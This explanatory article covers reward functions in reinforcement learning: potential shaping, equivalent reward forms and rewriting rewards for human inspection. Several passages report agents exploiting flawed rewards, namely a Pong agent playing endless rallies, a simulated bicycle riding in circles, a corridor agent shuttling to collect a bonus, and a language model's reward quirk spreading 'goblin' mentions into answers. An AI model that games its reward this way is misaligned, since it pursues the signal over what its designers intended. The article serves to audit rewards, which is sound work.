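# Rewriting reward functions into simpler equivalent forms for inspection

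## Reward functions and why people want to read them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each step the agent receives a number, its reward, and training shifts its behaviour towards whatever brings in more reward over time. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. Designers have to express everything they want from the agent through this function, so a mistake in it is serious, because an agent that learns well will become good at doing the wrong thing.

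Reading the reward function before training anything is an obvious precaution. For a board game, this takes a minute (one point for a win, nothing otherwise). For a robot or a chatbot, the reward function is often a neural network that engineers have fitted to human judgements, and it can't be read line by line. Reward functions of any kind are also difficult to interpret because two that look nothing alike can make exactly the same behaviour optimal. Some researchers have tried to use this equivalence by rewriting a reward function into a simpler one with the same consequences and reading that instead.

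### The basic quantities

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each starting state, transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), a discount factor γ and a reward function. The transition probabilities, or dynamics, give the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this chance depends only on the current state and action. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, write the reward as R(s, a, s′), so that it can depend on the state the agent left, the action it took and the state it reached.

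A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory of states and actions, and the return of a trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) explains that a γ below 1 keeps the sum of discounted rewards finite even if the interaction never ends, and favours rewards that come sooner. One can also read discounting as a chance of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step.

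Three more quantities follow from the return, each relative to some policy π. The value function is the return to expect from a state, the action value is the return to expect if the agent first takes a particular action, and the advantage is the difference between them:

V(s) = E[G | start in s, follow π]

Q(s, a) = E[G | start in s, take a, then follow π]

Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An optimal policy is one whose value, in every state, is at least as high as any other policy's. There can be several, but they all share the same value function, V⋆, which satisfies Bellman's equation:

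V⋆(s) = max over a of E[R(s, a, s′) + γ V⋆(s′)]

In words, the best achievable value here is the best available combination of reward now and discounted value at the next state.

### The corridor

An agent moves among three states in a row, A, B and G. From A it can stay or go to B. From B it can stay, go back to A or go on to G. In G it can only stay. Moving from B to G earns 1, every other action earns 0, and γ = 0.9. Actions always succeed.

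An agent that walks straight from A to G earns 0 on the first step and 1 on the second, so its return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. An agent that stays at A for ever gets 0. One that dawdles at A for a single step and then walks gets 0.81. Working backwards with Bellman's equation gives V⋆(G) = 0, V⋆(B) = 1 and V⋆(A) = 0.9, and from these the rest follows:

| Move | Reward | Action value under the optimal policy | Advantage over the optimal policy |
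|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0 | 0.81 | −0.09 |
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Stay at B | 0 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| B back to A | 0 | 0.81 | −0.19 |
| B to G | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stay at G | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A different policy would have different advantages. If an agent picks among its available moves at random, the value is 0.6 at A and about 0.73 at B. Under this policy, going from A to B has an advantage of 0.06, and staying at A has an advantage of −0.06.

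The agent's behavior also depends on the discount factor. With γ = 1, the agent loses nothing by delaying, since it can always collect its reward of 1 later. With γ = 0, both moves from A are worth 0, because the reward is two steps away. Murphy works through the same three settings on a slightly longer grid and treats the choice of γ as part of the design, like the choice of reward.

### Where rewards come from

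The corridor's reward fits in one line, and designers write many rewards this way. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward for a standard simulated walking robot, which adds terms for survival and forward movement and subtracts a penalty for control effort. But some rewards are hard to write. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out that the reward for a robot scrambling an egg must be a function of its sensor readings, and it is unclear how anyone would write that function. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) observe that a driver balances many considerations and that the exact trade-off is hard to specify.

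Reward functions written by a language model can also be wrong. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, asked Gemini 3 to write reward functions for setting pandemic lockdown rules, dosing insulin and driving on a highway. They scored each one by how closely its ranking of 500 trajectories matched the true reward's ranking. Giving the model an extremely detailed description of the true reward often produced no better match than giving it no description. Learning the reward's weights from comparisons worked better.

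Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem for observed, optimal behaviour. Part of the appeal is that a reward often describes behaviour far more compactly than a policy does, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recalls. If the corridor had a thousand rooms, the policy would need a thousand entries, while the reward would still be "1 for reaching the end". But demonstrations underdetermine the reward. Someone who watches an expert walk from A to G could explain it by a reward of 1 for the last step, 5 for the last step, or 1 for every moment spent in G. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes, because it makes every policy optimal. According to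 *Reward Compatibility* (2025), infinitely many candidates remain however many demonstrations one collects. Practical methods therefore add a rule for choosing among them. Ng and Russell favoured rewards that separate the demonstrated policy as sharply as possible from worse ones. The later maximum-entropy method assumes that the expert produces each trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. This counts against the all-zero reward, which would make aimless wandering just as likely as a purposeful walk.

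Learning from preferences needs no expert, only someone who can recognise good behaviour on sight. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They then fitted a neural network r̂ to the answers through the formula

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σ r̂ over clip 1) / [exp(Σ r̂ over clip 1) + exp(Σ r̂ over clip 2)]

Fitting means adjusting the network until it gives high probability to the answers people gave. The probabilities come from the Bradley–Terry model. As with chess ratings, the gap between two scores predicts how often one side wins. Under the corridor's own reward, a clip of the walk from A to G totals 1 and a clip of two steps spent at A totals 0, so the model predicts that people will prefer the walk about 73% of the time. Christiano and colleagues used only 900 comparisons, gathered in under an hour, to teach a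 simulated hopping robot to do backflips. But the formula uses only the difference between totals, so adding 5 to every reward changes no prediction when the clips are of equal length. The researchers recognised that their data could not determine such an offset, and normalised the network's output to a mean of zero.

### Why watching the trained agent is a weak check

The usual way to check a learned reward function is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does. This catches some faults without anyone having to read the reward function. For example, when Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless identical rallies.

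Jenner and Gleave (2022) note in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* that training a policy in a complex environment can be very expensive, which makes it hard to compare several candidate rewards quickly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that a trial run on a humanoid robot can be risky as well as expensive.

A bad result is also hard to interpret. If the agent behaves badly, the reward may be at fault, or the training may have failed even though the reward was fine. Gleave and colleagues count the second case as a false negative. It can happen because reinforcement learning experiments are known to vary widely from run to run. Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list other choices that could affect the result, including the learning algorithm, the network architecture and the amount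 of computation. They also point out that when human approval supplies both the training signal and the final evaluation, the two will tend to fail together.

A good result can also mislead, because an agent can perform well even when its learned reward is flawed. In preference learning, the agent and the reward are usually trained together, and that agent is the one people observe. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, froze learned rewards and trained new agents on them from scratch. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, training the original agent for longer improved its performance but made the new agents worse. They suspect that a well-trained agent supplies mostly clips of good running, so the reward model learns little about the bad running that a new agent starts with. In a small two-room world where the agent should stay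 in the inner room, some new agents ended with almost no true reward. The learned reward had spurious high values in the outer room, which the original agent rarely visited. Averaging five reward networks fixed this case. These experiments used small environments and simulated human answers, and McKinney and colleagues note that failures in larger tasks may have other causes.

McKinney and colleagues accept that these concerns do not matter if the original agent works and only needs to behave passably in the exact training environment. In that case, the agent can be deployed and the reward discarded. They object to describing this as learning a reward, because the reward has only been used to train a policy. Jenner and Gleave make the related point that people learn rewards rather than policies largely because they hope to reuse the rewards when conditions change.

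A test run can miss errors in a learned reward that matter only when the environment changes. Gleave and colleagues give an example with three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. In testing, the agent correctly goes to A, so the learned reward passes. If the environment then changes so that the agent can't reach A, it goes to C, the state the user likes least. Suppose the true rewards for A, B and C are 3, 2 and 1, and the learned ones are 3, 1 and 2. The agent loses nothing in the test, but after the change it gets a true reward of 1 when it could have had 2. Testing in more environments would help, but Jenner and Gleave observe that it is often hard to say in advance which ones matter, and that training a policy in all of them is typically infeasible.

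A model's behaviour may reveal a fault in its reward function only after the model has been released. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly comic example, in which the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. The cause was a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and the habit spread to answers outside that personality. Staff identified the cause by examining the reward's scores. They found that in 76.2% of the datasets they audited, it rated answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training.

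### One set of instructions, many versions

There is a good case for reading a reward function before any agent trains on it. What the reader finds depends on which of several equivalent forms the function is written in.

If the advantages in the last column of the corridor's table were the reward function, an agent trained on it would still walk from A to B to G, because each step on that path has a reward of 0 and every detour includes a negative reward. Staying at A forever would bring −0.09 at each step, for a return of −0.9, so walking to G would still return 0.9 more than staying. Switching to this reward function lowers the return of every policy that starts at A by the same 0.9, which leaves the differences between policies unchanged.

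The two columns look very different to a reader, though. The only positive number in the original marks the goal, while the new column has no positive numbers and nothing that singles out G as the goal. The entry that stands out most is a penalty of 0.19 for stepping back from B to A. This penalty is a by-product of potential shaping, which adds to each reward a term determined by the states before and after the move, but an auditor might think the designer meant to discourage retreat. Any choice of one number per state gives such a rewriting, so even this three-state corridor has infinitely many versions.

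Learned rewards are especially likely to take one of the less readable equivalent forms, because people who compare clips tend to give credit for progress towards a goal as well as for reaching it. Christiano and colleagues found signs that their learned rewards also gave positive values to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. Jenner and Gleave propose reward preprocessing, which replaces the learned reward with a simpler equivalent before anyone inspects it. Without some such step, an auditor who finds a penalty of 0.19 in a reward fitted to a few hundred comparisons cannot tell from the number alone whether it is a mistake or part of a harmless rewriting of the correct reward.

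## Potential shaping: the change that never alters the best policy

A potential is any function Φ that assigns a number to each state. Potential shaping adds two terms to the reward for every transition. It adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Choosing these numbers takes no knowledge of how the environment behaves. In the corridor, suppose Φ(A) = −2, Φ(B) = −1 and Φ(G) = 0, so that each potential is minus the number of steps left to the goal. The rewards then become:

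| Move | Original reward | Added term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0 | 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Stay at B | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B back to A | 0 | 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8 | −0.8 |
| B to G | 1 | 0.9 × 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 |
| Stay at G | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent now earns a reward for idling at A and loses 0.8 for turning back, but the best policy and the ranking of all the others are unchanged.

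### Why the added terms cancel

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) to the reward when the agent enters state s′ and subtracts Φ(s′) when it leaves on the next step. Discounting shrinks the subtracted amount to γΦ(s′), so the two cancel.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, write this out as a telescoping sum, a sum in which neighbouring terms cancel. Over three steps, the added terms come to

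[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Over T steps the same cancellation leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the trajectory never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards zero and takes the first term with it. The return under the shaped reward is therefore

G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

The policy does not affect the start state, so every policy's return from s₀ shifts by the same amount. If the start state is random, every policy's expected return shifts by the same average amount.

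In the corridor, an agent that walks straight from A to G now earns 1.1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.9, up from 0.9. An agent that stays at A forever earns 0.2 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, up from 0. An agent that shuttles between A and B forever earns 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.38 per round trip. Each trip counts 0.81 times as much as the one before, so the total is 0.38 / (1 − 0.81) = 2, also up from 0. Each return has risen by exactly 2, which is −Φ(A).

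The round trip earns a positive amount, although people sometimes say that loops earn nothing under potential shaping. Bahrpeyma (2026) correctly states in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a loop can earn shaping reward, but no policy can get ahead of another by looping. An agent that stays at A for two steps earns the same amount as the round trip, 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38.

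There is a second proof, which Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, sets out in lecture slides. If one subtracts Φ(s) from both sides of Bellman's equation for the original reward, and adds and subtracts γΦ(s′) inside the expectation, the result is Bellman's equation for the shaped reward. This gives the new value functions directly, and similar identities hold for every policy, optimal or not:

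V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The amount subtracted depends on the state, not the action, so the actions available in a state keep their order. The advantage, Q − V, doesn't change. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. For example, waiting at A for one step before walking to G lowers the return by 0.09 under either reward (from 0.9 to 0.81 originally, and from 2.9 to 2.81 after shaping).

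If Φ is the optimal value function V⋆, the shaped problem has an optimal value of zero in every state. In a deterministic world like the corridor, each move's shaped reward is its advantage. This explains the puzzling penalty of 0.19 for stepping back from B to A. The original reward is 0, V⋆(A) is 0.9 and V⋆(B) is 1, so the shaped reward is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19.

### When the cancellation fails

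The proof works only if the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) disappears. This happens when γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, meaning all potentials lie within some fixed range. With finitely many states, Φ is always bounded.

With infinitely many states, shaping can change behaviour. Jenner and colleagues give the example of an endless line on which the agent starts at 0 and can only walk outwards, to the left or to the right. Any reward on this line is the shaping term of some potential. For example, with γ = 0.9, setting Φ(n) = 10 × (0.9⁻ⁿ − 1) at position n on the right and Φ = 0 on the left produces a bonus of 1 for each step to the right and nothing for steps to the left. This potential grows as fast as discounting shrinks it, so the leftover term tends to 10 instead of 0. An agent that was indifferent before will now always go right.

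Tasks that end need another condition. If an episode stops at step T, the leftover term depends on T and the final state, both of which the policy can influence. The usual solution is to set Φ = 0 at every terminal state.

The corridor example shows what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose Φ(G) = −2 and the other two potentials are 0. The reward for stepping from B to G is now 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8. If the episode ends at G, the walk from A has a return of 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.72, and the agent does better by staying at A forever. If the agent instead remains at G, it receives 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2 at each further step, and these rewards have a total discounted value of 2 on arrival at G. The walk then has a return of −0.72 + 0.81 × 2 = 0.9, as it did originally. Ending the episode removes the later rewards that would have offset the penalty for entering G.

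With γ = 1, discounting does not remove the leftover term. Klassen's slides therefore assume that every policy eventually reaches a final state where no more rewards are available, and set the potential there to 0.

### Bonuses that backfire

Researchers first studied potential shaping as a way to help agents learn. When a reward arrives only at the end of a long task, a designer may add bonuses along the way, a practice called reward shaping. Some of these bonuses have taught agents the wrong behaviour. Klassen quotes a 1998 paper by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

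The same thing happens in the corridor if the designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for stepping from A to B. Walking to G now earns 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. Moving back and forth between A and B forever earns 0.5 / 0.19, or about 2.63, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced bugs like these to bonuses that are not differences of potentials. To offer the same 0.5 safely, the designer could set Φ(B) to 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, and the other potentials to 0. The step from A to B still earns 0.5, but the step back now costs 0.56, and after discounting this wipes out the bonus exactly. The final step to G also earns 0.56 less, so the whole walk has its original return of 0.9. (Ng and colleagues were mainly interested in speed, and showed that well-chosen potentials can cut learning time substantially.)

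### Why no other bonus is always safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any additive term other than potential shaping will make a suboptimal policy look best for some reward function and some dynamics. A designer who knows nothing about the reward function or the dynamics can therefore safely add only potential shaping. Ng and colleagues identify one other safe change, which is not additive: multiplying the whole reward by a positive number.

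Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, use a small construction modelled on the 1999 proof. Let F be the proposed extra term. There are three states, and from state 1 the agent can go straight to state 3 or take a detour through state 2. Once at 3 it rests there for ever. Assume that resting earns no extra reward. (If it did, one could subtract that amount from every transition, which is itself potential shaping with the same Φ in every state.) The detour then collects more of the extra reward than the direct route by

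Δ = F(1, 2) + γF(2, 3) − F(1, 3)

For potential shaping, Δ is always 0. Conversely, if Δ is 0 for every choice of states 1 and 2, with state 3 fixed, then setting Φ(s) = −F(s, 3) reproduces F, so F is potential shaping. Any other F therefore has a nonzero Δ for some choice of states.

Suppose Δ is positive, and let the true reward be Δ/2 for the direct route and 0 for everything else. Without F, the direct route is better by Δ/2. With F, the detour gets an extra Δ and is better by Δ/2. For example, a lone bonus of 0.5 for stepping from state 1 to state 2 gives Δ = 0.5. If the true reward for the direct route is 0.25, the agent should take the direct route, but the bonus makes the detour worth 0.5. When Δ is negative, the same construction works with the two routes swapped.

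Lu and colleagues applied this argument to games with several players, each with their own reward and potential. In these games, potential shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, which are the combinations of policies where no player can gain by changing only their own policy. Adding other terms to the rewards can eliminate these equilibria.

A bonus that is not potential shaping can still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular environment. In the corridor, for example, a bonus of 0.05 for stepping from A to B does not change the best policy, because shuttling earns about 0.26 and walking to G earns 0.95. If the reward for reaching G drops from 1 to 0.2, however, walking there earns 0.23, and the same bonus makes shuttling the best policy.

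Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, prove that any non-trivial environment has reward terms that leave the best policy unchanged but don't fit the potential form. They also built a method that adjusts a bonus only where it would otherwise reverse the agent's preference between actions. The method needs estimates of how valuable the actions are in that environment under that reward. Potential shaping doesn't need these estimates, which someone rewriting a reward before training anything usually won't have.

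### What if the designer knows something about the environment?

The 1999 proof allows for any dynamics, including a jump from any state to any other. Most designers know more than that about their environment. In the corridor, for example, the agent can't get from A to G in one step, so if states 1, 2 and 3 are A, B and G, the direct route in the proof doesn't exist. Ruling out such jumps might make room for other safe bonuses.

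Jenner and colleagues show that partial knowledge of the dynamics usually doesn't allow any other additive term. They represent this knowledge as a list of possible transitions, each of which can have any probability, including zero. All other transitions are impossible. The list has what they call distinguishing actions if, whenever a state can lead to two next states, a different action could lead to each. Loosely, this means the list leaves open that the agent can choose between the two. Under this condition, potential shaping with a bounded Φ is still the only additive term that preserves the best policies for every reward and for all dynamics that fit the list.

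Their example is a gridworld, a standard test environment in which the agent moves between neighbouring squares. A designer may know that the agent can't teleport across the grid, but not where the walls are or how reliably the agent moves. The new theorem covers this case, which Ng and colleagues' theorem doesn't.

The corridor also meets the condition, because each move has its own action. Its list allows only one outcome per action, so the dynamics are fully known. So in a deterministic world like this, not knowing the reward is enough to rule out every other additive term.

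The condition matters, though. Suppose the agent always starts in a room with a single button that sends it at random to the left room or the right room, with no way back. A bonus of 5 for landing in the left room isn't potential shaping if nothing else changes, but it doesn't alter the best policy, because no policy can affect where the agent lands. The list lacks distinguishing actions here because the two destinations share one action.

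### Shaping as a gradient

Jenner and colleagues reached this result through an analogy with physics. A hiker who climbs from a valley to a summit gains the same height by every route. Physicists call a force field conservative when the energy needed to move between two points is likewise independent of the route, and such a field is the gradient of a potential. On a network of states, the ordinary gradient assigns to each step the difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Jenner and colleagues add the discount factor:

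(grad Φ)(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is the shaping term. Adding up discounted rewards along a trajectory, which gives the return, corresponds to adding up a force along a path.

A reward function is called conservative if any two infinite trajectories from the same state have the same return. For finite trajectories, this means the return depends only on the first state, the last state and, because of discounting, the number of steps. The shaping terms in the corridor have this property, which is why going from A to B and back earned the same 0.38 as staying at A for two steps.

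The telescoping sum proves that shaping with a bounded potential is always conservative. The reverse also holds, and the proof is short. If F is conservative, write G(s) for the return it gives along any infinite trajectory from s, and set Φ(s) = −G(s). Since G(s) = F(s, a, s′) + γG(s′) for any possible step,

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = −γG(s′) + F(s, a, s′) + γG(s′) = F(s, a, s′)

So F was potential shaping all along.

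The stronger theorem follows from this. Suppose F preserves the best policies whatever the original reward is. If the original reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal. Every policy must remain optimal after F is added, so all policies must earn the same return from F. For any two trajectories from the same state, distinguishing actions let us choose dynamics under which the agent can follow either one with certainty. The two trajectories must therefore have equal returns under F, so F is conservative and hence potential shaping.

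This argument also proves that if an additive term preserves the best policies for every reward and all allowed dynamics, it adds the same constant to every policy's return. It therefore preserves the ranking of all policies, including the bad ones.

### A local test: the curl

Nobody can compare every pair of infinite trajectories, but Jenner and colleagues offer a test that looks only two steps ahead. In physics, the curl of a field measures its tendency to circulate, and a conservative field has none. Their version compares two routes of two steps each with the same start and the same end, a pair they call a diamond. If one route goes through state x and the other through state y, the curl is

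[R(start, x) + γR(x, end)] − [R(start, y) + γR(y, end)]

Potential shaping adds the same total discounted reward to any two paths with the same start, end and length, so the difference between them is always zero. The lone bonus of 0.5 for stepping from A to B is not potential shaping, because going from A to B and back earns 0.5 while staying at A for two steps earns nothing.

The test also says something about rewards that are more than pure shaping. The curl of a sum is the sum of the curls, so shaping a reward leaves all of its curls as they were. Compare waiting at B for one step and then entering G with entering G at once and resting there:

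| Version of the corridor's reward | Wait at B, then enter G | Enter G, then rest | Curl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 1 + 0 = 1 | −0.1 |
| Shaped with potentials −2, −1, 0 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9 | 2 + 0 = 2 | −0.1 |
| Shaped with V⋆ (the advantages) | −0.1 + 0 = −0.1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | −0.1 |

Waiting reduces the return by 0.1 in every version, which gives an auditor a way to assess the 0.19 penalty for stepping back from B to A. With the penalty, going from A to B and back earns 0 − 0.9 × 0.19 = −0.171. Staying at A for two steps earns the same amount, −0.09 − 0.9 × 0.09 = −0.171. Both routes earn 0 in the original reward, so the penalty doesn't make retreating worse relative to waiting. An auditor who has a trusted reward can subtract it from the suspicious one and check whether the difference has any curl.

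Zero curl doesn't always show that a reward is pure shaping. Suppose a corridor forks into two branches that never meet again. No two routes end in the same place, so the curl is zero for any reward, including one given for going left. Jenner and colleagues prove that zero curl is sufficient when the list of transitions is diamond-complete, meaning that after any two different steps from the same state, the agent could reach a common state with one more step.

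Diamond-completeness is sufficient but not necessary. The corridor itself lacks it, since from B the agent can go to A or to G, and there is no state that it can reach in one step from both. Yet working through the corridor's diamonds shows that only potential shaping has zero curl there. The option to stay put in each state supplies enough pairs of routes to settle the matter. (The same calculus has a counterpart of divergence, which Jenner and colleagues use to select one standard reward from each family of shaped versions.)

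### Potentials that change over time

So far Φ has been fixed. In 2012 Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed that the potential can change while the agent is acting, provided that the shaping term is

γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

The potential of a state is the same when the agent leaves it as when the agent entered it, so the terms still cancel and the discounted total is still −Φ₀(s₀). Suppose Φ(A) is −2 at the start and −3 from the next step on. An agent that stays at A earns 0.9 × (−3) + 2 = −0.7 on the first step and 0.9 × (−3) + 3 = 0.3 on every later step. The discounted total is −0.7 + 0.9 × 3 = 2, the same as with the fixed potential.

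Bahrpeyma warns that this guarantee is easy to lose in practice. Many learning systems store past transitions and train on them again later. If a system keeps the old potential for the state the agent left but recalculates the potential for the state it entered, the terms no longer cancel. In the example, every stored step spent at A could then count as −0.7. Recalculating both potentials with the current Φ avoids this error, but the shaped problem then changes slightly each time Φ changes.

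Bahrpeyma argues that when the potential depends on the learner itself, for instance on its current value estimates, any guarantee applies to an enlarged problem whose states include the learner's internal quantities and does not carry over to the original environment. A potential that changes over time also makes the reward harder to read, because the reward for a given move then depends on when the agent makes it, and a single table can no longer display it.

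### Potentials that depend on actions

*Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan, 2003) extended potentials to state-action pairs, which lets an adviser recommend an action instead of only marking some states as promising. The shaping term becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the agent's next action.

The terms cancel as before, but the remainder is now −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions in the same state. In the corridor under the optimal policy, staying at A is worth 0.81 and moving on is worth 0.9. If the potential is −0.2 for staying at A and 0 for everything else, the value of staying rises to 1.01, and an agent that picks the action with the higher value will stay. To act correctly, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before it compares actions. Without this correction, rewriting the reward with an action-dependent potential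 can change the best policy.

Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, combined both extensions in an ambitious proposal. They wanted to take any reward function an adviser might suggest and translate it into a potential, with the usual guarantee. Their method learns a second value function Φ alongside the main one, using the negative of the advice as its reward. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies

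Φ(s, a) = −advice(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

on average, and rearranging this gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice(s, a). The shaping term thus reproduces the advice. They argued that the only correction needed was the initial potential Φ₀, so that starting from Φ₀ = 0 would make any correction unnecessary.

If the shaping term ends up equal to the advice, the agent is effectively training on the original reward plus an arbitrary extra reward, which, by the 1999 theorem, can't be safe in general. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identifies the error in the proof. The remainder at step t is the current potential Φₜ(s, a), which equals the initial potential only on the first step, so starting from zero doesn't remove the need for a correction.

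They confirmed this on a two-by-two grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and deliberately bad advice that rewarded moves away from it. Agents using the 2015 method did not settle on the best policy, even when made to explore more. The original experiments had tested only good advice, on a larger grid and a pole-balancing task, so the failure had gone unnoticed.

When Behboudian and colleagues added the current potential back at each decision, the agent found the best policy, but good advice slowed its learning. They instead recommended leaving the reward unchanged and letting the advice influence the agent's choice of actions directly, with a weight that fades to zero during training.

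## What it means for two reward functions to be equivalent

Potential shaping preserves the ranking of all policies in every environment with the same discount factor. Someone simplifying a reward may not need that much. If a robot will only work in one building, a change that is harmless there may be good enough. If training reliably finds the best policy, the ranking of the others may not matter. Under weaker requirements, more reward functions count as equivalent, but a rewrite that is safe under one definition of equivalence can be badly wrong under another.

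### Same best policy or same ranking?

Two reward functions can have the same best policy but rank other policies differently. Suppose the corridor's reward also includes a penalty of 5 for stepping back from B to A. The best policy still walks from A to B to G and earns 0.9. An agent that always leaves A but turns back from B half the time has a return from A of about 0.76 without the penalty and about −3.03 with it. Idling at A earns 0 in both cases, so the penalty makes this agent's policy worse than idling. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such pairs of reward functions exist in every environment except those with one state and two actions.

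Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe every rewriting that keeps exactly the same best policies. They call these optimality-preserving transformations. To build one, choose any number Ψ(s) for each state. Then choose new rewards R′ so that

E[R′(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] = Ψ(s) for every action that was optimal in s,

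and so that the left side is smaller than Ψ(s) for every other action. By Bellman's equation, Ψ is the optimal value function of the new reward, and the same actions attain it.

This allows many different rewards. For example, with Ψ = 0 everywhere, one can give 0 to every best action and −1 to every other action. In the corridor, going from A to B, going from B to G and resting at G would each get 0, and the other three moves would get −1. This reward is easy to read, but it only lists the best moves. It omits the penalty of 5, and it gives waiting at A for a step the same −1 as turning back, although waiting lowers the return by only 0.09 under the original reward.

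Skalse and colleagues point out that learning algorithms often don't find the best policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking.

### One environment or every environment?

A button lights a green lamp or a red lamp with equal chance. One reward function gives +10 for green and −9 for red, and another gives 0.5 for either. The average reward for pressing the button is 0.5 under both functions, so each policy has the same average return under both.

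Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution, after the symbol for the next state. Two rewards differ by S′-redistribution if, for every state and action,

E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)]

where the average is over the next states that the action can lead to. The agent chooses the action but not the outcome, so only the average affects its choices.

The average depends on the dynamics, though. If someone rewires the button so that green comes up 90% of the time, the first reward averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 9 = 8.1, and the second still averages 0.5. If the agent can instead walk away for a reward of 1, walking away is better under both rewards before the rewiring. Afterwards, pressing the button is better under the first reward, but not under the second.

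Potential shaping can also add 9.5 to the reward for green and subtract 9.5 from the reward for red. But these amounts cancel when the agent leaves the lamp, so the two versions stay equivalent no matter how often each lamp lights.

S′-redistribution also allows any change to the reward for an impossible transition, because outcomes with probability zero don't affect the average. In the corridor, a reward of 50 for jumping straight from A to G makes no difference unless the corridor changes to make that jump possible.

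Skalse and colleagues call it masking when rewards can vary freely on some set of transitions, either the impossible ones or the larger set of unreachable ones. Suppose the corridor had a cellar with stairs up to A but no way down. Climbing the stairs would be possible but unreachable for an agent that starts in the corridor, so the reward for climbing them wouldn't affect any trajectory the agent could produce.

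Potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling (multiplying every reward by the same positive number) all preserve which policies are optimal. Masking impossible transitions is a special case of S′-redistribution, but masking unreachable transitions is not, because it can change what the agent would do if it were placed in a state it can't reach on its own.

### When two rewards rank all policies alike

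Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a fixed environment exactly when they differ by some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses the same result to measure distances between reward functions.

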